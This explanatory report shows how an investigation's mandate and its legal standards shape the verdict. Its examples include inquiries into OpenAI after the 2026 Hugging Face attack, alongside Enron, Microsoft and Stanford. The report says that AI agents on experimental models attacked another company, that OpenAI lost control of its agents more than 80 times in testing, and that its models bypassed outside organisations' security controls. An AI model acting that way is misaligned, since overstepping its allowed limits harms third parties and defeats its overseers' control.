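# How the question put to an investigation shapes its verdict on an AI developer

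## Who investigates an AI developer, and what is each inquiry able to conclude?

An inquiry into an AI developer tries to establish facts about a company that builds advanced AI systems, its staff, or the systems themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest such companies, faced many inquiries between 2024 and 2026. The companies ran some of these themselves. Others were run by law firms that the directors hired, by outside research groups and auditors, or by public authorities with the power to demand documents. News coverage tends to reduce the result to a word or two, such as "cleared", "fired" or "sued". Those words mean little unless the reader knows what the investigators were asked to examine, because they normally reach a verdict only on that.

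Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) set out the little that was publicly known a few days later. The dismissals raise three separate questions.

OpenAI says the three employees violated its policies on handling sensitive information, which they deny. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, quotes their reply that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Nobody had made public what the information was or who received it, so an outsider could not determine whether the three had broken the rules.

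Company policy hardly matters to whether the company acted lawfully when it dismissed them. Most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason that the law does not forbid, so a dismissal can be lawful even if the employee broke no rule. Conversely, the law may protect an employee who breaks a confidentiality rule by reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on social media that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, withheld judgment on whether the firings were right, which is a separate question.

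The safety of the company's AI is a separate question. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether something similar could happen again depends on the models and on how OpenAI contains and monitors them, not on who opened which file. A person can therefore consistently believe that the researchers broke a rule, that OpenAI fired them lawfully, and that its AI is dangerous, or the opposite on all three.

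### The terms

Every inquiry has a *mandate*, a written or agreed statement of what it should examine, over which period, with which evidence, and what it may conclude. Lawyers also call this the scope or the terms of reference. For example, a surveyor hired to inspect only a house's roof has a narrow mandate, so if her report doesn't mention the drains, that isn't evidence that they work.

The *commissioning party* is the person or body that orders the inquiry, chooses who conducts it and receives the result. In a house sale, for example, either the buyer or the seller could hire the same surveyor, but they would hope for different findings.

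The *substantive standard* is the rule investigators measure conduct against. A roof inspector could ask whether a roof meets the building code or whether it will last ten more winters, and an old roof can pass one test and fail the other. Investigators looking at an executive's conduct might ask whether it broke company policy or whether it required dismissal, which is a much harder standard to meet.

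The *standard of proof* is how probable a fact must be before an inquiry treats it as established. Suppose a landlord says that a tenant smashed a window. To recover the cost of the glass in a civil court, the landlord must show that the tenant more likely than not did it. To convict the tenant of a crime for breaking it, a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence can make the tenant liable for the cost but not guilty of the crime.

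A *special committee* is a small group of directors who hold the board's authority over one matter, and it often oversees an outside law firm. An apartment building's board would do something similar if the treasurer's brother bid for the roofing contract and two members with no tie to him chose the roofer on the board's behalf.

In this report, a *finding* is what the inquiry itself concluded, as distinct from what the commissioning party later decided or announced. In the case of the three researchers, the public has seen OpenAI's announcement but not any findings behind it.

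### The kinds of inquiry

A large AI developer can face seven kinds of inquiry, which differ most in whether anyone can force the company to hand over evidence. The entries below describe the usual case, but contracts and local law create exceptions.

| Inquiry | Commissioning party | Power to compel evidence | Usual question | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal investigation | Management | Over staff, who risk their jobs if they refuse; none over outsiders | Did an employee break company policy? | A private finding, then a personnel decision |
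| Law-firm investigation | The board or a special committee | Over current staff, through the company; none over people who have left | Did someone's conduct justify or require action by the board? | A confidential report or oral briefing, sometimes a public summary |
| Outside technical investigation of an incident | Usually the developer | None; the developer decides on access | What did the AI system do, and why? | A technical report with stated limits |
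| External review of a risk report | Usually the developer | None | Does the evidence support the developer's account of the danger? | A written judgment, often with reservations |
| Compliance audit | Usually the company, sometimes because a law or a customer demands it | None beyond what the contract or the law provides | Does the company meet a stated law, standard or policy? | An opinion or certificate, often with exceptions |
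| Public authority's investigation | The authority itself | Subpoenas and similar demands, which a court can enforce | Did the company break a law that the authority enforces? | Closure, a settlement or a formal complaint |
| Court case | Whoever sues or prosecutes | Orders for documents and sworn testimony, with penalties for refusal | Has that party proved its claims? | A binding judgment, usually public |

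Managers who run an internal investigation can often read the company's logs and messages within hours, faster than any outsider can, but they judge on the employer's behalf. A law firm working for the board is somewhat more independent. One such firm reviewed the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Such a firm's report usually falls under legal privilege, the right to keep communications between a client and its lawyers from courts, authorities and the public.

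Outside researchers need a developer's invitation to investigate it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two AI safety groups, Redwood Research and METR, access for six days, according to Nolan, who notes that critics considered the time and access insufficient. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. Such groups also review *risk reports*, in which a developer argues how dangerous its own models are. The reviewer of a risk report judges an argument the developer has already framed, whereas an incident investigator has to reconstruct an event.

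Audits may become more common because OpenAI and other developers accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Koch describes one of its four commitments as working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. An auditor checks a company against a stated requirement, such as its own security policy, while an evaluator typically tests what a model can do or tends to do. A company could keep the commitment by using either one, leaving the other question unexamined. Duball points out in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the framework is also nonbinding, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

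Public authorities and courts can compel evidence, but they answer narrower questions than people often assume. An authority can act only on the laws it enforces. A judge decides the claims the parties bring, and a judgment for the company may mean only that the other side failed to prove its case.

### The public inquiries of autumn 2026

Several American authorities responded to the Hugging Face attack, beginning with requests. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency and accountability from the company. A demand letter by itself compels nothing. On 21 August Alabama, which had signed a multi-state letter to OpenAI earlier that month, opened its own investigation. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*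 (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office asked whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" violated the state's consumer protection laws and poses a continuing risk of harm to its citizens. This wording, in an announcement that already referred to a "complete lack of oversight", treats the lack of safety as given and leaves mainly its legal consequence open.

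California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An investigative subpoena is an order to produce documents or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. California's Government Code gives this power to the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, and if the recipient refuses, the department can ask a court to order compliance. Duball reports that the subpoena sought details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said developers have a responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, in testing as well as in service. The legal question his office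 meant to answer was whether OpenAI had failed in that responsibility.

California and OpenAI dispute how much the subpoena produced. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says that the company has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Duball reports that, according to OpenAI, the company had by 30 September notified 100 outside organisations whose security controls a model had bypassed or whose websites and services it had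 harmed. The two numbers are hard to compare, because one incident could affect several organisations and another could stay inside OpenAI.

On 16 November the investigation became a court case. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the 31-page filing in San Francisco Superior Court accuses OpenAI of testing its technology without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. It also alleges a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. AP put the nuisance claim in its headline, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

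A court could find that OpenAI described its safeguards misleadingly but did not create a public nuisance, or that it created a nuisance even though all its public statements were accurate. Neither finding would require a judge to decide whether OpenAI's AI is safe in general. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants monetary damages and an order to stop the risky activity. The complaint's title, however, lists civil penalties, which punish the defendant and go to public funds, whereas damages would compensate a victim.

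The state makes the claims in its complaint "based on information and belief", a legal formula for facts that a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove, though phrases such as "entirely foreseeable" and "stonewall" make the complaint read like a verdict. Since filing, the attorney general's office has also been a party to the lawsuit, so its account of the attack is one side's case. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That could be true and still be no defence, since a rival's similar conduct does not make OpenAI's lawful. No ruling had become public by early December 2026.

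The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, is looking at the whole AI industry. A senior official described the aim as uncovering the dangers that the technology may pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency began the inquiry earlier in 2026 and extended it to METR, a group that reviews AI developers.

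On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its equivalent of subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the demands ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The list fits the agency's two main legal tests. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and such claims would appear in marketing materials. A practice is *unfair* if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

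Whether this technology is dangerous is a wider question than either test covers, so the FTC may learn a lot about dangers it has no power to rule on. For example, it is unclear how far an attack on another company from inside a research environment counts as an injury to consumers.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its stock market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) read this as apparently confirming Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence for that is thin, since the FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The demand for testimony is the latest step on the public record. To bring a case, the commissioners must by law have "reason to believe" that a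 violation occurred, and a judge would then decide whether one did.

These cases and the dismissals at OpenAI differ in four ways that largely determine what each inquiry can conclude. The first is the mandate, since California began with a single attack while the FTC's demands extend to advertising and privacy. The second is the standard, which was company policy for the three researchers and is consumer law for the FTC. The third is who commissions the inquiry. OpenAI judged its own staff, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix safety incidents immediately, as Curi notes. The fourth is who controls publication. Anyone can read California's complaint, but the contents of the FTC's demands became public through an unnamed source, and OpenAI has released only a few sentences about the three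 researchers.

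## How can the mandate settle the result before the evidence is read?

The parties to an inquiry normally settle its mandate before anyone reads the evidence. The mandate sets the subject, the period, the people whom the investigators may question or judge, the sources of evidence, and the conclusions they may reach. Narrowing any of these rules out findings that the evidence might have supported.

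Suppose an AI developer hears a rumour that its engineers skipped a safety test before releasing a model, and hires a law firm to investigate. If the mandate covers only that model, the firm cannot discover that the engineers skipped the same test on the previous two models. If the firm starts from the week of the release, it misses the meeting two months earlier where managers cut the testing budget. If it interviews only current staff, it never hears from the engineer who objected and resigned. If it sees signed checklists but no test logs, it can establish that somebody signed for the tests but not that anybody ran them. And if it may conclude only whether someone broke company policy, it cannot report that the policy is too weak, even if every witness thinks so.

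A firm could work honestly under all five limits and truthfully report that it found no violation. The limits also make one another harder to notice. Lawyers who see only the checklists have no reason to ask about the budget meeting, so they may never realise they need a wider mandate.

### Enron in 2001

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Two inquiries with different mandates examined some of the same deals within about six months, and both reports are public, so the effect of the mandate is unusually easy to see.

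Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran investment partnerships, known as LJM, that did business with Enron. Some of that business went through four entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to cover Enron's losses on its investments. The Raptors relied largely on Enron's own shares to pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, questioning how Enron accounted for these deals. She soon identified herself and proposed that Enron hire independent lawyers and auditors to review them. Lay and the general counsel, James Derrick, instead chose Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that already worked for Enron and had advised on some of the LJM deals.

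The firm described its task in a letter to Derrick dated 15 October 2001, reprinted in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002). It had agreed with Derrick not to second-guess the advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, not to analyse every deal in detail, and not to gather evidence as fully as lawyers would for a lawsuit. It would decide only whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a broader investigation.

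On 28 October, after Enron had announced large losses on the partnerships, its board set up a special committee under William Powers, a director. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) described a much wider task.

| Part of the mandate | Vinson & Elkins, August to October 2001 | Powers committee, October 2001 to February 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a fuller inquiry | Deals between Enron and the partnerships that Fastow and other employees ran |
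| Period | No stated dates; LJM began in June 1999 | No stated dates; the earliest deal went back to 1997 |
| People | Current Enron staff and two Andersen partners | Anyone willing to talk; Fastow refused on most matters |
| Evidence | Interviews and selected documents, with no check of the accounting | Close study of the deals with accounting advisers, but limited access to Andersen's papers |
| Permitted conclusions | Whether to investigate further | What happened, what went wrong and who was responsible, but not why Enron went bankrupt |

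Vinson & Elkins concluded that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation. It reported that Enron's staff had generally followed the approval procedures and that nobody it interviewed could name an LJM deal that was bad for Enron. It also reported that Enron and Andersen both called the accounting "creative and aggressive" but saw nothing technically wrong with it. However, it warned of a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge against earnings from LJM deals and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity.

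The Powers committee found that Enron had overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarters of 2000 and 2001, and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships, money he should never have received.

Much of the difference between the two reports comes from the test of new facts. Enron's executives and auditors already knew most of what Watkins described, because they had designed or approved the deals. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2002, a congressman read out a Vinson & Elkins partner's explanation that no further inquiry was needed because senior officers were fully aware of Watkins's main concerns and had addressed them. Under that test, what the executives already knew counted against investigating them.

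The limit on evidence mattered just as much. Enron used a special approval form for each LJM deal. Vinson & Elkins checked whether the right people had approved the deals and was broadly satisfied, although the signature from the chairman's office was usually missing. Powers and colleagues studied the same forms to see whether they protected Enron. They found that the compliance boxes came pre-ticked and that some deals had closed before anyone completed the form, and they called the process a formality.

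The law firm also came close to the central problem but could not pursue it. Watkins had heard that LJM received a cash fee from the Raptors that repaid its whole investment. Fastow and the chief accountant said the fees were far smaller, but added that an early settlement in each Raptor had already paid LJM at least as much as it had put in, as the firm's own letter reports. Accounting rules allowed Enron to treat a Raptor as independent only if an outside investor's stake stayed at risk throughout. Whether LJM still had anything at risk was an accounting question, so the firm only recorded that Andersen was comfortable.

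Restricting interviews to current staff excluded Michael Kopper, who had worked under Fastow, bought Fastow's stake in LJM and left the company. The firm counted that sale as a reason to think the conflict of interest would go away. The committee later found that Kopper had wrongly received at least $10 million. A wider mandate might not have produced his testimony, since he refused to talk to the committee, but the committee's did produce the documents.

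Vinson & Elkins did not set out to examine Chewco, Kopper's own partnership. In November 2001, errors in accounting for Chewco and an LJM partnership forced Enron to cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by a total of about $500 million.

Powers and colleagues judged that the law firm's result was "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". They had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by studying the deals closely and consulting accountants, the two steps that Enron had ruled out and the firm had agreed to omit. They wrote with hindsight, and the board had not asked them to investigate the firm's inquiry, but the comparison between the two investigations supports their judgment.

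The committee's own mandate had gaps too. It could not compel anyone outside the company to cooperate, and its third member, Herbert Winokur, was a long-serving Enron director. A footnote in the part of the report that Baird and Picker (2002) reprinted in *Governance/Andersen* attributes the judgments on the board to Powers and Troubh alone.

Max Hendrick, one of the two partners on the inquiry, defended the law firm's work at the criminal trial of Lay and the former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says*, he testified that Lay and Derrick wanted a fast answer and that outsiders would have needed longer to learn the deals. He denied having conducted a whitewash. The firm's spokesman, Harry Reasoner, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight* that the firm should have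 done nothing differently.

The need for speed is a fair reason to hold a preliminary inquiry before a full one, but it does not explain why a preliminary inquiry into a complaint about accounting should leave out the accounting, as Representative Diana DeGette objected at the House hearing. An independent accountant might have examined one Raptor in the four weeks the firm spent on interviews and documents.

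### Microsoft in 2025

In February 2025 AP reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its targeting systems. Microsoft employees protested. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) reported on a review by its own staff and an unnamed outside firm. They had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

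Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. A more basic problem is that interviews with Microsoft's employees were unlikely to settle the question of harm. To learn whether a translated phone call led to an air strike, an investigator would need the military's records or at least the contents of its files. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reported that the company would not say whether anyone on the review had spoken to the Israeli military. The review was most likely to find no evidence of harm, whether or not any had occurred.

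On 6 August The Guardian reported a more specific allegation, that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store and analyse recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to examine it. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the question now was whether the unit was storing recordings it had gathered through such surveillance.

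Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message of 25 September 2025, that Covington's investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. He said they never opened the ministry's content, because the company does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The May review therefore almost certainly did not read any either, and Microsoft mentioned only interviews and documents in describing it.

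This time, Smith wrote that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's story. The ministry had stored data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, for example, and had used Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions.

The narrower question got a more informative answer than the broad one in May, although the evidence was of much the same kind. A company's records can show who bought how much storage, and where, but not who died. The investigators also knew from the Guardian's story which records to look for. Smith credited the newspaper with sources outside Microsoft who had information the company could not reach.

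Microsoft's decision still went further than its published finding. Storage in the Netherlands is consistent with a store of recorded phone calls, but it doesn't show what the files contained. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company, Covington and the technical consultants did not look at the files' contents, and that the factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, then cut off the services without publicly establishing that mass surveillance had taken place, as a company may do with a customer.

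The May verdict's claim that there was no evidence of a breach of the terms looked weak within about four months. The question of harm in Gaza got no new answer, because Covington's task was to examine the newspaper's allegation about surveillance.

Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 on a further inquiry, in which Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine how its local sales staff dealt with the ministry. The country manager and several other managers then left, amid claims that the Israeli office had not been open with headquarters. Microsoft declined to comment, and Globes relied partly on an unnamed source. If the claims are true, they also weaken the May review, which depended on what employees were willing to disclose.

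The public learned little about whether or how Microsoft's own safeguards had failed. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington advised Microsoft on improving its processes, and the company announced five measures, including stricter review of national security contracts before signing and a channel for anonymous concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the summary omits the departures in Israel.

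### When a narrow question is the right one

The simplest argument for a narrow mandate is speed. Vinson & Elkins gave Enron an oral report in four weeks. The Powers committee took three months, with help from a law firm and accountants, and still wrote that an exhaustive inquiry would need more time and resources than it had. If an AI agent may still be inside another company's network, its developer needs to know today which machines it has reached, and can find out later who approved the experiment. A narrow mandate also saves money, since every added subject brings more documents, witnesses and lawyers, and takes up the time of the engineers who have to fix the fault.

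Fairness matters most when an inquiry could lead to someone's dismissal. An employee can answer a charge that she sent a particular document to a particular outsider, but she can hardly prepare for an inquiry into whether she has ever broken any rule. An employer who searches years of anyone's messages will probably find some breach. For people in the position of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, a mandate confined to the alleged disclosure would protect against such a search, provided that it also let the investigators consider their defence that their jobs required the contact.

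The answer to a narrow question is also easier to check. Anyone with access to Microsoft's records could repeat Covington's search for storage in the Netherlands and get the same result, whereas two careful people could disagree about whether a company "respects human rights". The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack worked from seven agreed questions. Agreeing on the questions in advance makes it harder for either side to switch to different ones after seeing the answers.

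A narrow question is appropriate when a decision depends on a particular fact, the available evidence can settle it, and somebody else can take up what remains. Enron's inquiry did not meet the second condition, because nobody can assess a complaint about accounting without looking at the accounting. A limit is most clearly protective when it excludes the subject of the complaint.

Microsoft also had a good reason for the limit. It says it refuses to read any customer's files, and a cloud company that dropped that rule whenever the press made an accusation would do real damage. But the rule also kept Microsoft from learning the worst about a valuable customer, so it served the company as well as its customers. In September, to its credit, Microsoft stated the limit openly and acted on partial evidence. In May it had not mentioned the limit, yet it said it believed it had kept its human rights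 commitments, a much larger claim than interviews and documents could support.

Vinson & Elkins overreached in a similar way. Its modest finding that Watkins had told it nothing the executives didn't know may well have been true. But its conclusion that no wider investigation was warranted also depended on the executives having judged the deals correctly, which the firm had agreed not to examine.

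The conditions for widening an inquiry also matter. A preliminary inquiry does little harm if a reasonable doubt is enough to start a full one. Enron required new facts. Hendrick testified that Vinson & Elkins was not independent enough to carry out a full investigation, so the firm would also have lost the work if it had found them. Microsoft did widen its inquiry, but only after a newspaper supplied the specific allegation. By then the company may have been losing access to the most important evidence. Its final summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

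## How does the legal standard change the verdict on the same facts?

Two inquiries with the same mandate and evidence can reach opposite verdicts if they apply different standards of proof or different substantive standards. When a company announces only the verdict, readers have to guess which standards the inquiry applied.

### How sure the investigators must be

American civil courts mostly use two standards of proof. The Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions*, which federal judges in the western United States adapt when they explain the law to jurors, define both. Under *preponderance of the evidence*, the ordinary standard, jurors must think a claim is more probably true than not, which amounts to anything over 50%. Under *clear and convincing evidence*, they must firmly believe that the claim is highly probable. This standard is stricter than the ordinary one but less strict than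 the criminal one. Courts attach no number to it, but lawyers often put it at around 75%.

Suppose an executive told her board that a new AI model had passed a safety test, when it had failed. A law firm reads her messages, interviews her staff and concludes that there is a 60% chance that she knowingly misled the board. If the firm's standard is "more likely than not", it reports that she did. If its standard is "clear and convincing", it reports that the evidence did not establish this. Both reports are honest, but many people would take the second to mean that she told the truth, even though its writers think she probably lied.

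No general rule fixes the standard of proof for a private inquiry, so the commissioning party or its lawyers can choose one. Their choice depends on which mistake they consider worse. If 100 boards faced a case like this one and all dismissed the executive, about 40 would dismiss someone who had made an honest mistake. If they all kept her, about 60 would keep someone who had lied to them.

It makes sense to demand strong proof of misconduct, because the accused may lose a career. But a board also has to decide whom to trust with the company, and that decision can require less proof. Parents who thought it 40% likely that a babysitter had lied to them about an accident would find another babysitter, and nobody would expect them to prove the lie first. A director might feel the same about an executive who controls powerful AI. An investigation can therefore be fair in finding that misconduct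 was not proved, even if that finding is a poor reason to leave the executive in charge.

### Several probable parts can make an improbable whole

Most charges have several parts, called elements, which must all be true. To show that the executive misled her board, investigators might need to establish that her statement was false, that she knew it was false, and that it affected what the board decided. Suppose each element is 70% likely and they are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect the probability of the others. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%, so the charge is probably false even though each element is probably true.

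For the whole charge to be more than 50% likely, each of its three parts would have to be more than 79% likely. To pass 75%, each would need to be about 91% likely. Adding elements also makes a charge harder to prove under the same standard of proof. If five independent elements are each 70% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

The elements of a real charge are seldom independent. A message telling the executive about the failed test would be evidence both that her statement was false and that she knew it. If the three elements were either all true or all false, the whole charge would be 70% likely. At the other extreme, if no two of them could be false at once, their 30% chances of being false would add up to 90%, leaving a 10% chance that all three were true. The likelihood of the whole charge therefore depends on how the elements are related as well as on how strong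 the evidence is for each.

Courts do not always multiply the probabilities this way. Judges often give jurors a list of elements and ask whether the plaintiff has proved each one. Under that method, the plaintiff in the 70% case proves all three elements and wins. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), and legal scholars still disagree about it. The Ninth Circuit's general instruction, which asks whether "the claim" is more probably true than not, seems to favour judging the claim as a whole. In a private inquiry, nobody may have settled which method to use, so two careful investigators could agree on all the facts and reach opposite verdicts.

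### Stanford's inquiry into its president

The United States' federal definition of research misconduct has several elements of this kind. It covers fabricating data, falsifying data or results, and plagiarism. The act must also depart significantly from what researchers in the field accept, and the person must have done it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. An honest mistake doesn't count, however bad. The standard of proof is the ordinary one, a preponderance of the evidence, but the state-of-mind requirement makes the charge much harder to prove against the head of a laboratory, who may never have touched the data.

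In late 2022 Stanford University's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reported concerns about images in papers by the university's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne. Stanford's trustees set up a special committee, which hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Filip brought in five prominent scientists to assess the research. Their report came out in July 2023.

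The scientists looked at 12 papers, concentrating on the five for which Tessier-Lavigne was a principal author. They found apparent manipulation of research data by other people in at least four of the five. They found that Tessier-Lavigne himself had not manipulated data, had not known of the manipulation when the papers came out, and had not been reckless in failing to notice it. They also rejected the most serious allegation, that a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease rested on fraud he had helped to cover up, but judged that the work on that paper fell below normal standards of rigour.

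The panel's findings about the papers were damning, but it cleared him of the narrow charge. It also found that he had failed several times over about two decades to correct the scientific record decisively when people raised problems. And it noted that an unusual number of people in his laboratories, at different institutions and in different years, had manipulated data or worked below accepted standards.

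On the day the report appeared, Tessier-Lavigne announced that he would resign as president at the end of August and seek to retract three papers and correct two. He kept his professorship. He said he was stepping down for the good of the university, because debate about the report might call into question his ability to lead it.

It is consistent to say that he committed no research misconduct and that he should not remain president, because a university can want more from its president than the absence of fraud. If the trustees had asked whether he ran his laboratories as well as a university president should, the same evidence might well have led to an unfavourable answer. The Stanford report was useful because the panel described his conduct in enough detail for readers to apply a standard other than the definition of misconduct. If it had published only the verdict on misconduct, his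 resignation would have been hard to understand.

### What a board may do and what it must do

Boards face a similar gap when they decide whether to dismiss an executive. The seriousness of the executive's conduct could be rated from 0, for blameless, to 100, for the worst thing an executive could do. The board is permitted to dismiss the executive at a score of *P* or above and required to at *R* or above. *R* can't be lower than *P*, because a board is always permitted to do what it must do.

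"Dismissal was allowed" is true of any conduct at or above *P*, and "dismissal was not required" is true of any conduct below *R*, so both are true from *P* up to *R*. If a board may dismiss for almost any reason but must dismiss only for the gravest misconduct, *P* might be 2 and *R* might be 95, and both statements would be true over 93 of the scale's 100 points.

| Conduct | Seriousness | Dismissal allowed? | Dismissal required? |
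|---|---|---|---|
| Came late to one meeting | 1 | No | No |
| Often came to board meetings unprepared | 10 | Yes | No |
| Kept directors out of several important decisions | 50 | Yes | No |
| Gave the board a false account of a safety test | 90 | Yes | No |
| Stole from the company | 97 | Yes | Yes |

The scores and thresholds are invented, but the pattern holds wherever *P* is low and *R* is high. The unprepared executive and the one who gave a false account get the same pair of answers, though most people would want to keep the first and remove the second. If a sensible board would draw its own line at, say, 40, "allowed but not required" doesn't show which side of that line the conduct fell on.

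American company law puts the two thresholds very far apart. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the board manages the company and can normally remove an officer with or without a reason. If shareholders challenge the decision, courts apply the *business judgment rule*, under which they presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge does not consider whether the decision was a good one unless a shareholder overturns that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent in making it. Limits such as the laws against discrimination and retaliation still apply, and the executive's contract may entitle her to a large payment, but few of these constraints stop a board from removing someone it has lost confidence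 in.

The same deference protects a board that keeps an executive. Delaware directors can be liable if they consciously ignore signs of serious wrongdoing, but their duty is to respond in good faith, which may not require dismissing anyone. *R*, the upper threshold at which the law requires dismissal, is therefore very high, and in many cases it may not exist. An inquiry that asks only whether the law required dismissal will almost always find that it did not. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that Sam Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", it was describing conduct below *R*.

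Contracts can add a threshold in between. Disney dismissed its president, Michael Ovitz, in December 1996 after 14 months in the job. Under his contract he would lose his severance payment only for gross negligence or malfeasance, and he left with about $130 million. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have dismissed him for cause and saved the money. Delaware's courts found that nothing Ovitz had done met the contract's test, so Disney could dismiss him but not withhold his severance. They also found that the directors had not broken their legal duties, though the trial judge, William Chandler, wrote in 2005 that their conduct had fallen well short of the best practices of corporate governance.

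A company in this position can choose which of two true findings to publish, and neither describes what the executive did. "The board acted within its authority" sounds like support for the dismissal, while "his conduct did not require dismissal" sounds like an acquittal.

### Does the wording of a question shift the choice?

An investigation can consistently find that a dismissal was allowed but not required, because those are different questions. The psychologist Eldar Shafir studied whether people also answer differently when two questions amount to the same thing. If they do, an inquiry that asks whether there is reason to remove an executive might reach a different verdict from one that asks whether there is reason to keep her.

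In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), Shafir asked people to imagine being on a jury deciding which of two divorced parents would get sole custody of an only child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a fairly stable social life. Parent B had more extreme qualities, good and bad. B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems.

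Shafir asked one group which parent they would award custody to, and 64% chose Parent B. He asked another group which parent they would deny custody to, and 55% chose B. With only two parents, denying custody to one means awarding it to the other, so the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir argued that people look for reasons in favour when awarding and reasons against when denying, and that B offered more of both.

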